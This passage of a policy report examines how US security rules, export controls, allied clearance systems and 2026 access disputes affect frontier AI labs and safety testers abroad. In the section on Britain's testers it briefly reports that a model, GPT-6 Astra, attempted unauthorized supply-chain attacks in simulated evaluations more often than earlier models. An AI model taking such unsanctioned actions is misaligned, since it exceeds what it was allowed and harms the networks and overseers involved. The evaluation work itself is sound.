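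The damage would depend heavily on the work at the site. A developer serving customers from Bahrain would lose capacity, but it would have other copies of the weights and could send requests elsewhere, though responses would be slower. A developer training a model there could restart from a checkpoint if it kept one in another country, but only after finding another cluster of similar size, which could take months. An attack would also create some risk of theft, because emergency crews and contractors need access to a damaged building, though there is no public evidence that anyone stole weights in March.

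### Deciding by asset and jurisdiction

Brookings argues that the United States should decide which frontier AI assets and workloads can go to which countries, and on what conditions, rather than whether to allow frontier AI infrastructure abroad at all. The answer would depend on who operates the site, the host country's laws and alignment with American aims, and whether technical or contractual measures can reduce the risk.

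This approach fits the evidence better than a flat ban or a list of friendly countries. RAND's security levels show that a good location can't make up for poor security, and the Gulf strikes show that even strong security may not be enough in a dangerous place. A single rule for all foreign data centers would apply the same requirements to running a chatbot for Norwegian schools and training the next frontier model.

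The Diffusion Rule already made some of these distinctions, by workload, country and company headquarters. But it treated released and unreleased models much the same if both passed the computing threshold. A regime built on the Brookings approach could allow released models in an allied firm's data center and keep unreleased ones at sites that the developer or an American cloud company controls. It might allow state-linked sites to hold only finished models whose theft the government was prepared to risk.

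The paper is an opening sketch, and Brookings plans to develop the framework over the following nine months. It doesn't estimate how likely each risk is or name countries that would qualify. Google.org, Google's charitable arm, funds the project, and Google has a stake in the question because it owns many foreign data centers. The paper is still frank about the dangers of building abroad, and its funding doesn't make its argument wrong.

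Deciding case by case would also require officials to inspect sites, revisit their decisions when ownership or politics changed, and resist pressure to approve a project because it came with a large investment. A simple rule is cruder but less vulnerable to lobbying.

The strongest practical reason to build abroad is electricity. A large AI site can need a gigawatt or more, and in some parts of the United States a grid connection takes years. Some counties have stopped new data centers, and several US states are considering the same. Gulf states offer cheap energy, quick permits and money.

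Still, Brookings notes that the United States is among the fastest countries in the world at getting power to new data centers. Developers are also building their own power plants next to data centers to avoid waiting for a grid connection, though they still need gas turbines, which are scarce. The pause in Britain shows that close allies can have worse energy problems than the United States. Power is therefore a good argument only for sites in some countries.

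Training is the easiest work to move to wherever power is cheap, because it can happen far from customers, but it is also among the most dangerous to expose. Serving foreign customers benefits more from data centers abroad, because nearby machines respond faster. If power ran short in the United States, developers could serve more foreign customers from allied countries and use the freed capacity at home for training. This would fit with calls to keep frontier training in the United States, but it would put more copies of the weights of released models abroad.

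## Would allied clearances and export exemptions carry over to AI?

Allied clearances and export exemptions would help some foreign labs, but none would let a London lab work with colleagues in California as freely as it does now. The US government could rely on British vetting of a British researcher, and some license requirements might no longer apply if it treated frontier models as defense items. But allied clearances cover particular people, sites and contracts, while staff from many countries share code and models all day at an AI lab. The arrangements also apply mainly to classified information and defense items, which do not include commercial models.

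### General security agreements

Two governments usually sign a general security agreement before exchanging classified information. Each promises to give the other's information substantially the same protection as the other does. Under the NISPOM text reprinted by CustomsMobile, the agreement also limits what the recipient may do with the information, but it doesn't oblige either side to share any. A separate industrial security agreement sets out how classified information reaches contractors. If two countries had no general agreement, Department of Defense guidance from 2012 let officials write the security terms into an agreement about a single program.

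The United States and Britain signed their general agreement on April 14, 1961, and an Industrial Security Annex followed on April 18, 1984, according to a later treaty text from the UK government. In 2000 a British defence minister told Parliament that the 1961 agreement was still classified (Hansard (2000)). The United States doesn't publish a list of its partners because some asked for confidentiality.

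The UK government's *International Classified Exchanges* (2020), a guide for security officials, explains how Britain confirms a clearance to another government. If an American contractor wanted to give classified work to a British firm, the process would run roughly like this:

1. The contractor asks DCSA, the Pentagon's security agency, for an assurance about the firm.
2. American officials send British officials a request form.
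3. British officials check whether the firm's site has a facility clearance, known in Britain as List X, and reply to the American officials. They don't give the firm a certificate that it could show to customers.
4. If the site has no clearance, the American side can ask Britain to consider starting the process. The firm can't apply for itself, and Britain won't clear a site on the chance that work will turn up.

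A developer's London subsidiary can't get a US facility clearance, but as a British company it could get a British one. It could then receive classified US information through the British government. It would need a classified contract first. DCSA's *International Transfers* requires all classified transfers between countries to go through channels that both governments have approved, so the developer couldn't simply use its own network.

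Individuals need a clearance too. Britain's Security Check allows access to other countries' material classified up to Secret, and its Developed Vetting allows access up to Top Secret. The United States confirmed in a diplomatic note, published by the UK government, that employees with suitable British clearances may see American classified defense items and technical data under the 1961 agreement.

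A country that shares classified information keeps control over who else can see it. An August 1948 policy in the State Department's historical records barred further use or disclosure of shared information until the country of origin approved. A British firm still needs written US consent before it gives American classified material to a subcontractor in a third country.

Access inside the firm also depends on nationality. A French engineer working in Britain usually needs written US approval to see American material classified Confidential or Secret. Someone with both British and French nationality can usually see this material without US approval, as long as British officials find no conflict of loyalty. Top Secret access is likely to be limited to people whose only nationality is American or British.

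### The exemptions for Canada, Australia and Britain

An export exemption, unlike a clearance, removes the need for a State Department license under the ITAR, the US export rules for defense items. Canada has had one for decades. Australia and Britain got theirs in 2024 under AUKUS, their defense partnership with the United States. AUKUS covers nuclear submarines (Pillar 1) and other advanced military technology, including AI (Pillar 2).

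The table compares the main terms. The terms for Canada come from several editions of the Code of Federal Regulations, and the terms for AUKUS come from the June 2026 text of its *Exemptions for defense trade and cooperation*.

| | Canada (section 126.5) | Australia and Britain (section 126.7) |
|---|---|---|
| Recipients abroad | Federal and provincial authorities, and Canadian-registered persons | National government agencies, and companies on a list of Authorized Users |
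| Territory | Use in Canada or return to the United States | Australia, Britain and the United States |
| Classified items | Not covered | Covered, but the rules for handling secrets still apply |
| Other main exclusions | Missile technology, and deals large enough to require notice to Congress | Anything on the Excluded Technology List, deals above a set value, and making major military equipment abroad |
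| Sending items to another country | License needed before export if the exporter knows of the plan | Separate US authorization needed |

All three allies tightened or adapted their own rules to get these terms. The State Department cut back the Canadian exemption in 1999 because it feared that defense goods were leaking to other countries through Canada. Canada responded with its Controlled Goods Program, which registers companies that handle such goods and screens their staff. The United States then widened the exemption again in 2001.

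The AUKUS exemption required the State Department to find that Britain and Australia had export systems comparable to the American one and gave US companies a similar exemption. The department made that finding in August 2024, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Defense Trade with UK and Australia Liberalized*. Australia had passed a law that year making it a crime to supply controlled technology to many foreigners inside Australia without a permit. Britain issued a general license that lets companies send most defense items to the other two countries without applying each time.

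If the United States offered a similar deal on frontier AI, it would probably ask allies to match its controls on model weights. A British law imposing such controls could protect a London lab's access to American models but also make it harder for the lab to employ people from outside the three countries.

### How well AUKUS has worked

The State Department (2024) created the AUKUS exemption in an interim rule in August 2024. The final rule, in the Federal Register (2025), took effect on December 30, 2025. By then more than 700 British and Australian organizations had become Authorized Users. During a three-month check, about 18 percent of license requests for the two countries involved items on the Excluded Technology List, which the exemption does not cover. The department processed those requests in 16.6 days on average.

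British companies have been slower than Australian ones to become Authorized Users. A trade association told MPs in October 2025 that Britain had roughly 250 and Australia around 600 (the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025)). Babcock, a large defense contractor, said the exemption let it work "a little faster", but it joined early and has experience with American controls, so its account may not be typical of small firms. A month earlier, an MP had reported industry's view that companies "still cannot really do anything" despite the approved list (Export Compliance Daily's *AUKUS ITAR Reform May Be Losing Momentum, UK Parliament Hears* (2025)).

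AUKUS has not solved the problem of carrying clearances between countries. Babcock's witness told the committee that the three countries still needed to agree which of their clearances and document markings were equivalent. Britain can confirm a clearance on request, but this is slower and narrower than letting a clearance follow an employee from one country to another. The engineering company Mott MacDonald complained that experts could lose their British clearance while working for an AUKUS partner and have to reapply when they came home.

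In April 2026 the committee asked the British government to explain within six months how it would achieve mutual recognition or continuity of clearances for AUKUS work, according to Beyond the Vote's *8th Report* (2026). The committee also found progress on Pillar 2 inadequate. A witness from techUK, a technology trade association, had told it that Pillar 2 had produced some test projects but only two innovation challenges. Pillar 2 is about military uses of AI, so even if it succeeded, a commercial lab in London would not necessarily get access to a frontier model.

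### Would model weights be covered?

The ITAR exemptions do nothing for an ordinary commercial model today, because a company doesn't need an ITAR license to share one. They would matter if the State Department added frontier model weights to the US Munitions List, its list of defense items. A London office could then receive weights under section 126.7 if it met several conditions:

- The American developer would have to register with the State Department, and its British subsidiary would have to pass government vetting and become an Authorized User.
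- The weights would have to stay in the three countries. Servers in Dublin and researchers in Zurich would need some other authorization, as would a London engineer who opened the weights on a trip to Paris.
- Each transfer would have to stay below the value limit. The State Department counts by shipment, but it isn't obvious how it would value a file that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to create and almost nothing to copy.
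- The weights would have to stay off the Excluded Technology List.

The last condition might be the hardest to meet. The list, in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126*, excludes specific parts of the Munitions List, including many missile items. In the final AUKUS rule, the State Department refused to remove an exclusion for technical data on submarines, despite a commenter's warning that it would disrupt AUKUS itself. The department said it still needed to review such transfers to protect critical technologies. If it thought frontier weights were dangerous enough to put on the Munitions List, it might well exclude them from the exemption for the same reason.

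Training methods would be covered only if they counted as technical data for a defense item. A general technique for filtering web pages probably wouldn't count. But if the weights were a defense item, unpublished details of how to train them could count as technical data, and a London researcher would then need the exemption or a license to receive those details.

The State Department also keeps control over defense items that an Authorized User makes from American technical data received under the exemption. If that rule applied to AI, a British subsidiary that trained a new model in London with American methods might need US permission to run it on a server in Frankfurt.

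#### The Commerce Department's rules

Commercial models are more likely to come under the EAR, the Commerce Department's export rules, as Anthropic's did in June 2026. The EAR have no list of approved British companies like the one for AUKUS. Exports to Canada have long been exempt from most license requirements for listed items, and in 2024 the Commerce Department gave Australia and Britain similar treatment.

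Favored treatment for allies helps only with the controls it covers. The June order against Anthropic required a license for every destination, so Britain's favored status made no difference to a researcher in London. Allied labs would be safer if the Commerce Department included an exception for them in any future rule on AI, as it did in the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule.

### The nuclear precedent

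The United States has previously cut off its closest ally from a technology the two countries had developed together. In August 1943, President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill signed the Quebec Agreement, which combined their countries' work on the atomic bomb. The two countries agreed not to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or share information about it with third parties without each other's consent. British scientists then moved to Los Alamos and other American sites to work on the project.

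The agreement was secret, and few members of Congress knew about it when the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 passed. The act made almost all information about nuclear weapons secret and barred the government from sharing it with any other country. Britain lost access to work its own scientists had helped with.

Britain decided in January 1947 to build its own atomic bomb. It tested one in October 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In 1958, Congress amended the law to let the government share weapons designs with allies that had made substantial progress by themselves. Only Britain met that requirement, and the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement that July.

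The US–UK Mutual Defence Agreement is still in force, but either country can refuse a particular transfer. The 2014 text, published by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, commits each side to share information only if it finds that sharing it would help its own defense without unreasonable risk. A later agreement with Australia on nuclear propulsion for submarines is weaker because it provides that each country "may" share information, where the US–UK agreement uses "will" (UK government, 2024).

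A Rolls-Royce executive told the Defence Committee that British and American companies can exchange information directly under the 1958 agreement, while the arrangement with Australia so far allows sharing between governments. An AI lab would need something closer to this direct exchange between companies than to an ordinary clearance.

#### What it suggests about AI

The 1946 act shows how Google DeepMind's London office could lose access to its own work. Having helped to build Gemini wouldn't give British researchers a right to keep working on it, and a new law might override one president's promise. The 1958 agreement suggests that an ally gets better terms when it has something to trade and when secrecy can no longer stop it from building the technology itself. But the Soviet Union's launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had also made the US government more eager to work with its allies,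 so Britain's own weapons were probably not the only reason it got those terms.

The comparison with the atomic bomb project is much weaker when it comes to who owns the secrets. The American government owned the bomb project, while private companies own frontier models and sell access to customers around the world. In 1946 Congress ended an exchange of nuclear information between the American and British governments. A similar AI law would separate an American company from its own overseas employees, giving the company a strong reason to lobby against it.

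Britain tested its first atomic bomb six years after the Atomic Energy Act of 1946 cut off its access to American nuclear research. A country that lost access to American frontier models could switch to open-weight models within days, though the best of those are Chinese and some months behind. Training its own competitive model would take longer and cost far more. Its researchers would keep what they had already learned about American methods, as the British physicists did when they returned from Los Alamos.

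The bomb project also shows the risk of relying on an ally's vetting. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, worked on the British team at Los Alamos. The Americans accepted Britain's assurance that he was safe, but he passed bomb designs to the Soviet Union. His confession in January 1950 set back talks on restoring nuclear cooperation. A London researcher who leaked model weights could do similar damage to any arrangement that relied on British clearances.

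### Sharing code every day

The procedures for sharing secrets suit documents, equipment and planned meetings. A British contractor who needs to discuss classified information at a company's site abroad should generally apply 20 working days ahead. The NISPOM rule lets a cleared employee hand-carry material classified up to Secret to another country, but only with the security agency's approval and a courier certificate valid for a single journey. A courier could easily keep a drive of model weights with them at all times, as required, but this procedure would be unworkable for researchers who change the model several times a day.

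For a long defense program, the two governments can approve a single security plan that covers the whole program, including its communications links, so the contractors don't need a new arrangement for every exchange. An AI developer could seek a similar plan, with an approved encrypted network between, say, a London office and a Texas data center, and a list of people allowed to use it. This seems the most realistic way to adapt the current system, though the plan would have to be attached to a government program.

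Staffing would still be difficult. Britain normally expects someone to have lived in the country for about five years before a Security Check, and about ten before Developed Vetting. A researcher who had just moved from Toronto or Bangalore might have to wait years for clearance. Britain also won't vet people before they have a confirmed need for access, so a developer couldn't get its London staff cleared in advance in case a future model became classified.

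Researchers from third countries would usually need American approval even if they already held an allied clearance. Reciprocal clearances would therefore save the US government a lot of work on a mostly British team but much less on a typical frontier lab. It would still have to review the lab's French, Indian and Chinese researchers one by one, or exclude them from the work.

The ITAR has separate exemptions for some employees with a second or foreign nationality. Under one, an Authorized User can share classified defense items with a British employee who is also a citizen of another country, if the employee has a clearance equivalent to Secret or higher and meets the other conditions. That exemption would help a British-Canadian researcher in London but not a Canadian colleague without British citizenship.

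The list of Authorized Users may be a better model for AI than individual clearances. The US and British governments could vet a developer's London site once and then let the company screen its own staff under agreed rules. The Commerce Department took a similar approach in June 2026, when it exempted Anthropic's foreign employees as a group. Officials would have to trust the company to spot a spy, and the allies would probably need a common security standard for the computers. When a commenter asked for harmonized cybersecurity standards under AUKUS, the State Department said this was outside the scope of its rule.

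### Five countries compared

The next table covers five countries where American developers have offices, customers or planned data centers. The last column is a judgment about how each country would fare under a defense-style regime, not current law.

| Country | Arrangements for sharing secrets | ITAR exemption | Likely position on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | General agreement from 1961, an industrial annex and a special nuclear agreement | Section 126.7 | Strongest, but foreign staff in London would be a problem |
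| Canada | Long-standing defense and intelligence partner | Section 126.5, without classified items | Strong for unclassified work |
| Japan | General agreement since 2007, and a newer clearance system for industry | None | Good for using models, less certain for research |
| France | Security agreement and an established clearance system | None | Possible for a specific program |
| UAE | Less clear from public records | None | Weakest for weights, despite easier access to chips |

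Canada's position is close to Britain's for intelligence but not for export exemptions. A commenter asked the State Department to bring Canada into the AUKUS exemption, but the department declined because Congress had written the law only for Australia and Britain. Canada's own exemption doesn't cover classified items, so a lab in Toronto would need separate authorization for classified model weights even if its staff had clearances.

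Japan long had few ways to clear people in private companies outside the defense industry. A law that took effect in May 2025 created clearances for people who handle sensitive economic security information, including company employees. These clearances might eventually help an AI lab in Tokyo, though the United States would have to decide whether to accept them for its own material. For now, American developers' offices in Japan mainly serve customers.

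American companies usually need a license to share ITAR-controlled items with France, even though its mature defense industry and nuclear weapons have given it plenty of experience protecting secrets. The two governments would probably need a separate agreement to cover a frontier lab in Paris, and a French clearance wouldn't determine whether the lab's staff from other countries could see American information.

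The UAE's access to chips doesn't give it access to secrets. The looser chip rules of July 2026 don't make Emirati clearances acceptable to the US government or allow a company linked to the Emirati state to hold frontier weights.

Switzerland may be the most awkward case for developers. Several have researchers in Zurich, but the country is outside AUKUS, has no exemption like Canada's and was not among the Diffusion Rule's 18 allies. If a future regime reused the current lists of favored countries, those researchers could lose access to work that colleagues in London were allowed to continue.

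## Have allies secured access to American frontier models?

No ally has a public, binding promise of access to American frontier models. Allied governments use them, and in October 2026 Britain announced that it would again test new ones before release. But their access depends on whether the developer, and increasingly the White House, is willing to allow it. Defense-sharing agreements don't help much because they cover classified information and defense items. Allies have therefore had to negotiate access to commercial models case by case.

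### The offer to the EU and the G7 summit

In early June 2026, after weeks of negotiation, Anthropic offered the EU access to Mythos. The EU lost that access days later, when a June 12 Commerce Department order required a license for every foreign user, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

Soon afterwards, European leaders met Trump, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and other AI executives at the G7 summit in Evian, France. They didn't discuss the order, and the meeting produced nothing conclusive, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis from the British defense think tank RUSI. There was also talk at the summit of a "trusted partners" scheme that would give certain countries access to the most advanced AI. Chatham House expected this to increase other countries' fears of being left behind.

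President Macron of France was blunter in public, warning that European governments couldn't build on models that might be switched off overnight (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026). Around the same time, the European Commission announced a package to strengthen Europe's own AI industry, and a British group including BAE Systems and Babcock announced plans for a "fully sovereign" frontier model. Projects of that size take more than a few weeks to plan, so the order probably wasn't their main cause, but it gave their supporters a very good example of the risk of relying on American models.

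The EU regained access slowly. The Commerce Department lifted the order on June 30, but ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, began testing Mythos 5 only in September. By then Anthropic had released Mythos 5.1, which ENISA didn't have, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*.

### The Sydney statement

The United States did agree to some language on access when the home affairs and security ministers of the Five Eyes intelligence partners (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, Britain and the United States) met in Sydney on August 25 and 26, 2026. Their communiqué, published in the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), commits them to work more closely with industry, "including enabling timely access to frontier models" for secure innovation and cybersecurity.

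The ministers set no deadline, didn't define "timely", and didn't say whether the access was for governments, testing bodies or companies that run critical infrastructure. If a developer gave a model to a few Australian banks six months after its American launch, the five governments could plausibly call that timely.

The ministers' wording on scrutiny was even weaker. They "discussed" which model characteristics might require additional government scrutiny, but published no list and did not promise to examine any model.

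The Commerce Department and the White House, not a home affairs ministry, had imposed the American restrictions that summer. So the US signature is some evidence of goodwill but doesn't bind the officials who had been deciding who gets access. Six days after the meeting, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to Britain's testers first.

### Britain's testers and Mythos 5.1

Leading developers have let Britain's AI Security Institute test their models before release, but only voluntarily. In April, for example, the institute found that a preview of Mythos was the first model to complete its 32-step simulated attack on a company network, which it did in three of ten attempts.

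Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on September 1 to approved partners in Project Glasswing. The Financial Times then reported that Anthropic had given the model to comparable American organizations before launch but not to AISI, the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute. Ruberry (2026) also reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit the model. AISI's director later acknowledged that the institute lacked access. Anthropic has not publicly explained its decision.

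OpenAI did share its new model, GPT-6 Astra, with AISI at about the same time. The Cabinet Office pointed to this when ITPro asked about Anthropic (*Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) confirms that the institute tested the model before its public release. AISI found that the model attempted unauthorized attacks in simulations more often than two earlier OpenAI models did.

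The table sets out the institute's access to the main American models of 2026.

| Model | When | AISI's access |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos preview | April | Tested it |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | June | Lost access during its evaluation because of the export order |
| Mythos 5.1 | September 1 | None before release |
| GPT-6 Astra | Around the start of September | Tested it before public release |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | September 22 | Reportedly none before release |
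| GPT-6.2 Astra | Results published December 1 | Tested it, but it is unclear whether this was before release |

### How much did Washington have to do with it?

On September 24, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reports that this office was also one of two White House offices behind the June request to limit GPT-5.6.

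*White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official, speaking anonymously, told Politico that the aim was to secure US systems before sharing the models with partners "because they're American companies," and that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Both companies declined to comment, and the White House didn't respond to either news organization.

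The request is therefore well supported. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, connected it to the three models the companies launched on September 22. It is less certain that the request also explains why Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1. Butcher (2026), in *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban*, wrote that a White House order prompted that decision. But the government has published neither the request nor its date, and Politico's report came more than three weeks after the launch.

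Anthropic's announcement of Mythos 5.1 is the best evidence that the government was involved. The company said the model was available only to a set of US organizations and that the company was coordinating with the US government to add domestic and international partners. Anthropic had also promised the government early access to new models as part of the June settlement, so it had reason to be cautious.

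OpenAI was able to give GPT-6 Astra to AISI, which is evidence against the view that the White House applied the same policy to every new model. American testers may have finished with it first, or the policy may have become stricter during September. Anthropic may also have been more careful than OpenAI because Washington had shut it down in June.

There is no public sign that the September request had legal force. Butcher called it an order, but most accounts describe it as a request. In practice the difference may have been small, because developers had seen how quickly the Commerce Department could impose a license requirement.

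### The October reversal and what followed

The White House dropped the request in October. The Telegraph reported on October 11 that developers could again share unreleased models with AISI, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Narayan confirmed the next day that the institute would keep its early access. Asked whether the arrangement would last, he told Bloomberg that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*.

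Representatives of Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters, whose report The Straits Times published as *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The only named official who confirmed the reversal in these reports was British. Neither government appears to have published any terms, so the White House could presumably make the same request again before the next launch.

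The Telegraph's account also covered Google DeepMind's models. If the September request did too, officials in London were waiting for permission to test models that researchers in the same city had helped build. The public reports mention no restriction on those researchers. A developer's London lab may therefore have had better access than the British government, the reverse of what usually happens with defense secrets.

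AISI has since published *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), which includes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards turned off. Ordinary customers don't get that kind of access, so OpenAI was evidently still cooperating closely. Anthropic's position is less clear, because the October reports don't settle whether it then gave the institute Mythos 5.1.

Access for testers is also separate from access for companies and agencies that want to use these models to defend their networks. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the US government must now approve the partner lists for Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's similar program, Daybreak. The White House calls participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources dispute that. The October reversal wouldn't add a British hospital or power company to either list.

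### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Two international initiatives from November may not offer allies anything more dependable. France, Canada and four other countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9, along with ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the signatories agreed to outside testing "where appropriate" and to sharing alerts about serious incidents, but they set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

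A company could keep those promises without giving any allied government a model. It could decide that testing by a foreign agency wasn't appropriate, or use an American tester. The alerts might be more useful, since a government could learn about a dangerous failure in a model it had never been allowed to test. But neither the United States nor Google signed. A company's signature also wouldn't exempt it from a US export order.

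The Manchester Compact is still only a British proposal. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants countries to agree on it during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency, based on the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). It would call for human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026).

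Independent checks could help AISI if the final text let a foreign government's testers carry them out, but an American auditor might satisfy the same wording. None of these elements would require a developer to keep supplying a model to an ally. The G20 is also an awkward place to negotiate such a promise, because China and Russia are members and the United States would hardly guarantee them its best models. Negotiations over rules on human control, however, need to include rivals. Krasodomski (2026), in *How the UK should push for safer AI*, argues that Britain's plan needs both the United States and China.

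Britain has also put international agreement ahead of a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). AISI will therefore keep relying on developers to volunteer their models for now. Ed Newton-Rex, a British campaigner on AI and creators' rights, argued after the Mythos 5.1 episode that an institute that depends on voluntary access "has no teeth" and that governments should make independent testing mandatory.

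### Guarantees, pooling and partnership

Woodward and Rogoyski of the University of Surrey propose that countries without their own frontier developers negotiate access guarantees. They argue that frontier models are becoming part of national cyber defense, and that the June order proved the United States can withdraw them in days, even from allies. Most countries can't train their own models instead, because the United States and China control about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier systems and the cost of training a leading model grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.

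A guarantee of access would mean little unless it came from the US government. A developer could promise a British agency uninterrupted service, but it would still have to obey an export order. When Anthropic withdrew its models in June, customers usually had no contractual remedy. Judging by what went wrong that month, a useful agreement would probably include a notice period, an exemption for named testing bodies and network defenders, and a quick way to appeal.

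Allies might still not trust American assurances of access. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier AI to GPS, the American satellite navigation system. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington. The two researchers conclude that such assurances are never fully credible, which is a problem for their first recommendation. They think AI is a harder case than GPS because private companies own the models and have obligations to shareholders as well as to their government.

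This is presumably why they propose guarantees as one measure among several. Countries would also run models on infrastructure they control, keep open-weight models as a backup, pool capability with their neighbors, train specialists and fix basic security weaknesses.

Chinese open-weight models are a weaker but not useless fallback for allies without access to American ones. In July, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, jointly tested one of them, Kimi K3. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test of 41 browser vulnerabilities, it never managed the most serious kind of exploit, which the best closed models achieved about 20 times. These tests measured attacking ability,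 but defenders also want models largely for finding flaws. China could also stop its companies from releasing future models, so an ally that relied on them would still depend on a foreign supplier.

Britain and Canada made a small start on pooling on October 13, when they agreed to share more information on frontier AI, including through Five Eyes channels, and to explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026). If only one of them could test a new model, the other might still learn the results, provided the developer's terms allowed it. But the agreement pools knowledge about models, not the models themselves. To build a competitive model together, the two countries would need shared data centers and much more money.

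Another proposal is a US-led public-private partnership, which could resemble a joint defense program, in which allied governments and AI companies would work together on frontier AI. Allies might contribute electricity, money, researchers and secure sites in return for agreed access. That would give them more leverage than a promise of access alone, because the United States would lose their contributions if it cut them off. The partnership could also give the United States a reason to accept allied labs as part of the project.

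Those labs would probably have to follow American security rules, including limits on staff from other countries. Developers would have to accept more government control over a commercial product, and countries left out would have even more reason to turn to Chinese models. The partners would also need to agree in advance on what happens when a president wants to suspend access, or the partnership would have the same weakness as a guarantee.

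### Would Washington agree to share its lead?

Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a British think tank, expects access to American models to get worse. McBride argues that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. Washington could therefore see a British-led network of safety institutes that depends on early access to American models as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad. After the Mythos 5.1 report, McBride called any British AI strategy that relied on AISI beyond the next two years "unserious".

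The October reversal is some evidence against this view, because lobbying by an ally changed American policy within weeks. But McBride's prediction covers two years, and Narayan's caution suggests that the British government hasn't ruled it out. The official who defended the September request also had a reasonable argument for a short delay. A model that finds flaws in widely used software gives an advantage to whoever has it first, and the US government wants time to fix its own systems.

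Allies reply that they need the models for the same purpose. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre found that, over 18 months, the best public models went from making almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack to completing more than half of it, at about £65 an attempt. Narayan said two government pilot projects had used frontier AI to find more than 1,000 possible weak spots. In late November, Burnham cited evidence that attackers had used AI against Britain's work and pensions ministry, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

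Allies need access to these models, but the need is not yet desperate. Woodward and Rogoyski acknowledge that most successful intrusions still exploit basic failings such as unpatched systems and default passwords, which a government can fix without Mythos. They worry that the gap between attackers and allied defenders will grow if attackers keep getting better models while defenders wait for permission.

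Cutting off allies also has drawbacks for the United States. Chatham House argues that excluding foreign safety institutes weakens the evidence and trust that governments would need in a shared crisis. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said that AISI has more overall capacity than CAISI. If so, Washington would lose some of the best testing available during a long exclusion, although expanding CAISI could reduce that loss.

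The two sides may disagree less than they seem to, because allies can do most of this work without holding model weights. A hospital protecting its network needs to send requests to a finished model. AISI needs earlier access, with safeguards turned off, but not necessarily a copy of the weights in London. The United States could allow both kinds of access and still keep its most sensitive weights and research at home. That compromise would suit allied governments and developers' foreign sales offices much better than it would suit the researchers in London and Zurich who help build the models.

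## Where would US security rules conflict with host-country law?

A US developer's office in London or Dublin has to obey local law, whatever the US government requires of the parent company. For defense companies, the conflict has mostly been over staff, because US rules treat people differently by nationality and most allies restrict employers from doing so. The companies and their governments have found workable compromises on staffing. Other conflicts are newer and less settled. For example, since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand access to a developer's models, including the weights.

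### Nationality discrimination in Britain

Suppose a US export license lets a developer's London lab use a new model but excludes the lab's Indian and Chinese researchers. Britain's Equality Act 2010 treats nationality as part of race, so taking the researchers off the project because of their nationality is direct discrimination unless an exception applies. The act has no general exception for obeying a foreign government, but Section 192 allows proportionate steps to safeguard national security. The official notes to that section give the example of denying people of a particular nationality access to sensitive information to guard against terrorist attacks.

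A defense company can still be liable for discriminating by nationality. In August 2022 Babcock took on Neva Narli, an engineer with British and Turkish nationality, to work on weapon-handling equipment for Britain's future Dreadnought nuclear submarine. It ended the engagement within days and later accepted that Narli's dual nationality was part of the reason. In *Mr Neva Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024), an employment tribunal upheld Narli's discrimination claim and rejected all three of Babcock's defenses: national security, an occupational requirement, and a condition imposed by a minister.

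The tribunal's written reasons, *Mr N Narli v Babcock Integrated Technology Ltd* (2024), describe a security letter from Babcock's customer that barred anyone who was "not a UK National" from certain material. Narli was a UK national. The ITAR, the US export rules for defense items, applied to other contracts at the same site but not to this one, so the case didn't settle whether a British employer can defend itself by citing a US export rule. The government's page on the case lists a later reconsideration, so parts of the outcome may have changed.

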